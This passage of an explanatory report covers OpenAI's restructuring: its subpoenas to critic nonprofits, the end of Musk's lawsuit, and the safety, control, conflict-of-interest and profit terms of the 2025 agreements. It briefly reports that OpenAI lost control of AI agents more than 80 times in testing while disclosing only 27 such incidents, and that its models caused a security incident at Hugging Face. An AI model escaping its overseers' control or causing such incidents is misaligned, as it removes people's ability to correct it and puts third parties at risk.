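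He also defended how OpenAI had gone about it. Deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, he said, and the delivery firm had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Lawyers usually start by demanding "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer who had also signed the May letter to Bonta, complained that the critics continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding, according to The Decoder.

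Kwon's explanation fits about half of the requests to Encode, because anyone who suspected that Musk was funding the campaign would want to see his donations and messages. The suspicion had some basis in the case of the Future of Life Institute, which Musk gave $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI offered little evidence that he was funding the others. The Midas Project was not especially new either, since it started months before Musk filed the federal case. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI directly, before the subpoena arrived, that it had no relationship with Musk.

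Encode's amicus brief is the best argument for subpoenaing Encode, but it is not a strong one. Encode was never a party to the lawsuit. In an amicus brief, an outsider advises the court on a legal question, in this case whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and helped with Not for Private Gain, said that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing such briefs. He added that Encode's brief already included information on its funding, and that Delaware's attorney general had filed an amicus brief in the same case. The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates had filed none. Page noted that, like Encode, they had campaigned against the restructuring. He was a critic himself, but anyone can check these facts in the court record.

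The breadth of the demands is harder for OpenAI to explain. Kwon said people were reading too much into the word "all". But OpenAI's lawyers knew how to write a narrower request, because for the August letter they asked only about Musk's involvement. For SB 53 they asked for everything and gave Musk's involvement as one example. They also asked for every document about OpenAI's own governance, a subject on which OpenAI has far better records than Encode.

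The timing of the subpoenas looks suspicious but proves little about whether OpenAI was punishing its critics. OpenAI sent them just after the open letter, while the legislature was debating SB 53 and the attorneys general were deciding whether to accept the restructuring. But August was also when the judge let OpenAI's claims against Musk go ahead, which would have given its lawyers a reason to gather evidence even without the letter. The Tech Oversight Project, an obvious target because it published *The OpenAI Files* with the Midas Project, had not reported a subpoena by late October.

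The evidence that OpenAI demanded too much is strong, but the evidence that it meant to silence critics is mostly circumstantial. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered similar cases for 20 years without seeing a company behave this way, suggested that OpenAI may have hired habitually aggressive lawyers and then failed to supervise them. That is plausible, but Lee didn't think it was much better than trying to silence critics, and it would not excuse Kwon, who defended the subpoenas after reading the complaints.

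The subpoenas could discourage criticism whatever OpenAI intended. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that nonprofits face large legal bills whether they comply or fight. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those bills.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI and had wide influence. But he argued that a company with a duty to all of humanity must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam contrasted the episode with the scandal over employees' exit agreements, when OpenAI had admitted its mistake and corrected it. In this case, Kwon defended the company's actions.

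Encode objected to the demands and refused to hand over its private communications. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon confirmed that Encode's lawyers had said some of the documents did not exist and had refused other requests. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote, adding that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. As of October, Johnston had also avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted. What the other recipients handed over, if anything, does not appear to be public.

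### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came with no conditions, that he had taken part in early discussions about a for-profit arm, and that a nonprofit board still controlled the company.

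The jury did not rule on those arguments because it found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that verdict on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. The time limit was three years, and much of the trial was about when Musk had learned of OpenAI's move towards profit. He testified that he had read only the first page of some documents OpenAI sent him. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

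OpenAI won the case, but the court did not approve the restructuring. The verdict form covered only the time limit for suing, according to The Decoder (2026), so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a duty to the public. Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for The Washington Post, told Bennett and Holmes that OpenAI could still present the result to future investors as a judge's endorsement.

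The trial also forced OpenAI and Microsoft to disclose information that the August signatories had requested but not received. De Vynck thought this would help the public understand OpenAI regardless of who won. For example, Musk's lawsuit made the Microsoft memo on investors' target returns public nine months after the open letter had asked OpenAI about its profit caps.

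## What became of the seven questions

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. They set out their conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a matching statement from Delaware, which together make up the restructuring agreements. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General said his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions. The group thought the outcome was much better than the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

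The agreements and the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI filed the same day, settle several of the August letter's questions, though the agreements were not a reply to it.

### The mission comes first, but only on safety

OpenAI still has a legal duty to put its mission ahead of profit in safety and security decisions. The certificate requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission in these decisions, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's ordinary duty to balance applies to all other decisions.

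This is more than OpenAI offered in May, and it uses the method Not For Private Gain had proposed, a binding clause in the certificate. But it is much weaker than the old operating agreement, which put the mission first in every decision. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of what the clause may not cover. If a safety bill threatened OpenAI's profits, the directors could weigh those profits against the mission when deciding whether to oppose it.

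The clause also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. OpenAI had not said how it interprets that phrase when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed its compliance in September. The group could not tell, for example, whether the nonprofit's safety committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

Evidence on whether the directors follow the clause is mixed. In August 2026 OpenAI paused many training and testing runs for its Astra models until they met stricter security standards, which probably slowed it relative to competitors. Not For Private Gain, however, rated the company "potentially noncompliant" because of the year's safety incidents. OpenAI had also made no changes since April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, despite committing to review it every year.

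On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC over OpenAI's safety practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so the court may never rule on the mission clause. But if the state proves its allegation, it will be hard to believe that the directors considered only the mission.

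The *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company in October 2026, goes further and says OpenAI removed safety from its mission. That claim is overstated. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from a mission statement, but Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission that the agreements protect. EyesOnOpenAI almost certainly publishes the report card, because the report card describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and EyesOnOpenAI (2026) announced that letter.

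### Control and the safety committee

The nonprofit has kept control in a narrower form. It alone appoints the PBC's directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

Not For Private Gain worried that investors could use this to remove directors who took the mission too seriously. If the nonprofit voted its 26 percent stake against removal, investors would need about 90 percent of all the other shares, assuming one vote per share. That percentage falls as OpenAI issues new shares and the nonprofit's stake shrinks.

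The nonprofit's strongest power belongs to its board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In 80,000 Hours' example of a profitable but harmful model, the nonprofit could still block the release, provided the harm counted as a safety or security issue.

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that it had met no pushback. This is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it is shown. But Not For Private Gain noted that outsiders do not know when or why the committee used its powers. The committee is older than the restructuring, so some of the delays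 may have come before it.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal structure. The delays are at least small exceptions to this if they cost OpenAI money. A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models caused a serious security incident at the AI platform Hugging Face. By September, the committee's role in it was still not public.

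The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, to run its grantmaking and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive.

The PBC must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, so the committee may be relying on PBC employees. That would make the committee dependent on the company it oversees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He does not seem to regard oversight as the nonprofit's main job.

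Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so if they voted to dismiss the PBC's directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. In response, the attorneys general required annual training for directors who serve on both boards and gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on its board. The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was joining its board. His appointment met the requirement about seven weeks early and added relevant expertise, but the other nine of the 11 directors can still outvote him and Kolter.

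OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026 (AP, 2026), so it may soon have many more shareholders. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive a listing. Removing those powers would require the nonprofit to consent and to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice.

### Directors' shares and outside interests

OpenAI does not appear to have said which of the nonprofit's directors will receive equity in the PBC. It would probably have to do so if it went public, since American companies must disclose their directors' shareholdings when they list.

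Musk's lawsuit did reveal how much some directors could gain in other ways. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Cerebras's shareholders included Altman, his fellow director Adam D'Angelo, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the contract, Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

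The table combines the interests listed by the *Report Card* and Not For Private Gain.

| Director of the nonprofit | Also on the PBC's board? | Business interests connected to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including $1.7 billion in the energy company Helion |
| Bret Taylor | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
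| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, a major customer, and held Cerebras shares |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data center fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No | None listed |

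The *Report Card* calls the Cerebras, Helion and Sierra ties "a pattern of self-dealing". The ties alone do not prove self-dealing. A contract with a director's company can be good for OpenAI, and the director may have stayed out of the decision. But outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. They also cannot tell whether the old limits on conflicted directors' votes still apply.

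The attorneys general required a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but let the PBC's board decide who qualifies. On the most lenient reading, a director fails the test only by working for OpenAI. Only Altman would fail, and the head of a large customer would qualify as independent.

### What replaced the profit caps

OpenAI removed the profit caps, as Altman had said it would. In return, the nonprofit received 26 percent of the PBC, a stake then valued at about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that will give it more shares only if the PBC's shares become at least ten times as valuable within 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

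The nonprofit's latest tax filing shows that it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are probably the warrant. If so, the filing gives the warrant's value but not the number of shares it covers.

The nonprofit's percentage has probably fallen since. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all the money bought new shares, the nonprofit now owns about 22 percent, worth roughly $190 billion.

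Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends largely on how fast OpenAI grows. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion in 2030, ten times its value in October 2025, and paid all of it out, investors' targets under the 2023 terms disclosed at Musk's trial would have grown to about $820 billion, leaving the nonprofit about $4.2 trillion. A 26 percent stake would give it only $1.3 trillion. If OpenAI took until 2040 to reach $5 trillion, the targets would have exceeded that amount, and the nonprofit would have received little beyond its own 2 percent under the 2023 terms.

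These figures leave out the warrant, investors who joined after 2023 and any fall in the nonprofit's percentage. Even so, they suggest that the new stake is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI grows slowly and worse if AGI makes the company enormously valuable within a few years, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

The attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check that the deal was fair, which counts in the deal's favor. EyesOnOpenAI still asked Bonta in May 2026 for an independent valuation of what the nonprofit was owed. Not For Private Gain also warned that the warrant, which pays out only after very rapid growth, could tempt the nonprofit to favor speed over caution. This matters because the nonprofit's own committee decides whether to halt releases.

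So far the nonprofit has given away little of its new wealth. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026).

A billion dollars is about 0.6 percent of the assets in the tax filing. Private foundations must pay out 5 percent a year, which here would be more than $8 billion. The nonprofit is exempt because it is legally a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains. It also has a practical reason for giving less, since nearly all its wealth is in shares of an unlisted company, which are hard to sell quickly.

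### AGI and the stop-and-assist commitment

OpenAI is now free to commercialize AGI. The nonprofit has no right to govern AGI beyond the SSC's powers and its say over the PBC's directors, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", but conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing. The loss could matter soon, since Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

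The signatories got more of what they wanted on the Charter. The attorneys general required the PBC to adopt it as the principles for carrying out the mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions". In September 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website and still included the stop-and-assist commitment.

OpenAI did not write the Charter into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the new company. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI dropped the Charter altogether, but they would find it much harder to show that OpenAI should have stopped competing with a particular rival. OpenAI has not explained how it would put the commitment to stop competing into practice.

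### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI does not appear to have published the operating agreement or any estimate of the profits above the caps. The trial revealed investors' targets, but not how much profit OpenAI expected beyond them.

The public now knows more about the new structure, since anyone can read the PBC's certificate and both restructuring agreements. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law would not have required. OpenAI had published no such report by September 2026 and, more than a year after the restructuring, still does not appear to have done so. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover the SSC's staff and decisions, directors' conflicting duties and the effect of a listing on nonprofit control.

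The attorneys general have better access than the public. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet them at least every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. California Attorney General Bonta still resorted to subpoenas in his safety investigation. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI "thwarted" the inquiry and handed over little more than public material. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

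### How much the letter influenced the terms

There is little evidence that the August letter changed the deal. Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating OpenAI's plans for a year and a half, so the investigation began more than a year before the letter. Jennings's review also began before the letter.

Other campaigns had sought the main concessions before the letter did. By May 2025, Not For Private Gain had proposed the mission clause, and OpenAI had offered the nonprofit the power to dismiss directors. Before the deal, Dorff and Whitmer thought the attorneys general were "focused on the right issues" and that OpenAI's board was listening to its critics.

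The organizers claimed little influence for the letter. When the restructuring was complete, Not For Private Gain thanked the signatories of its April letter, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, former employees and other public advocates. It cited the August letter only in a footnote, though it had helped organize that letter. EyesOnOpenAI calls itself one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation and OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control, but OpenAI announced that decision three months before the August letter.

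The letter may still have added pressure, since it was published while the attorneys general were negotiating. The requirement for public annual reports is the concession closest to the letter's call for transparency, although nothing on the record connects the two.
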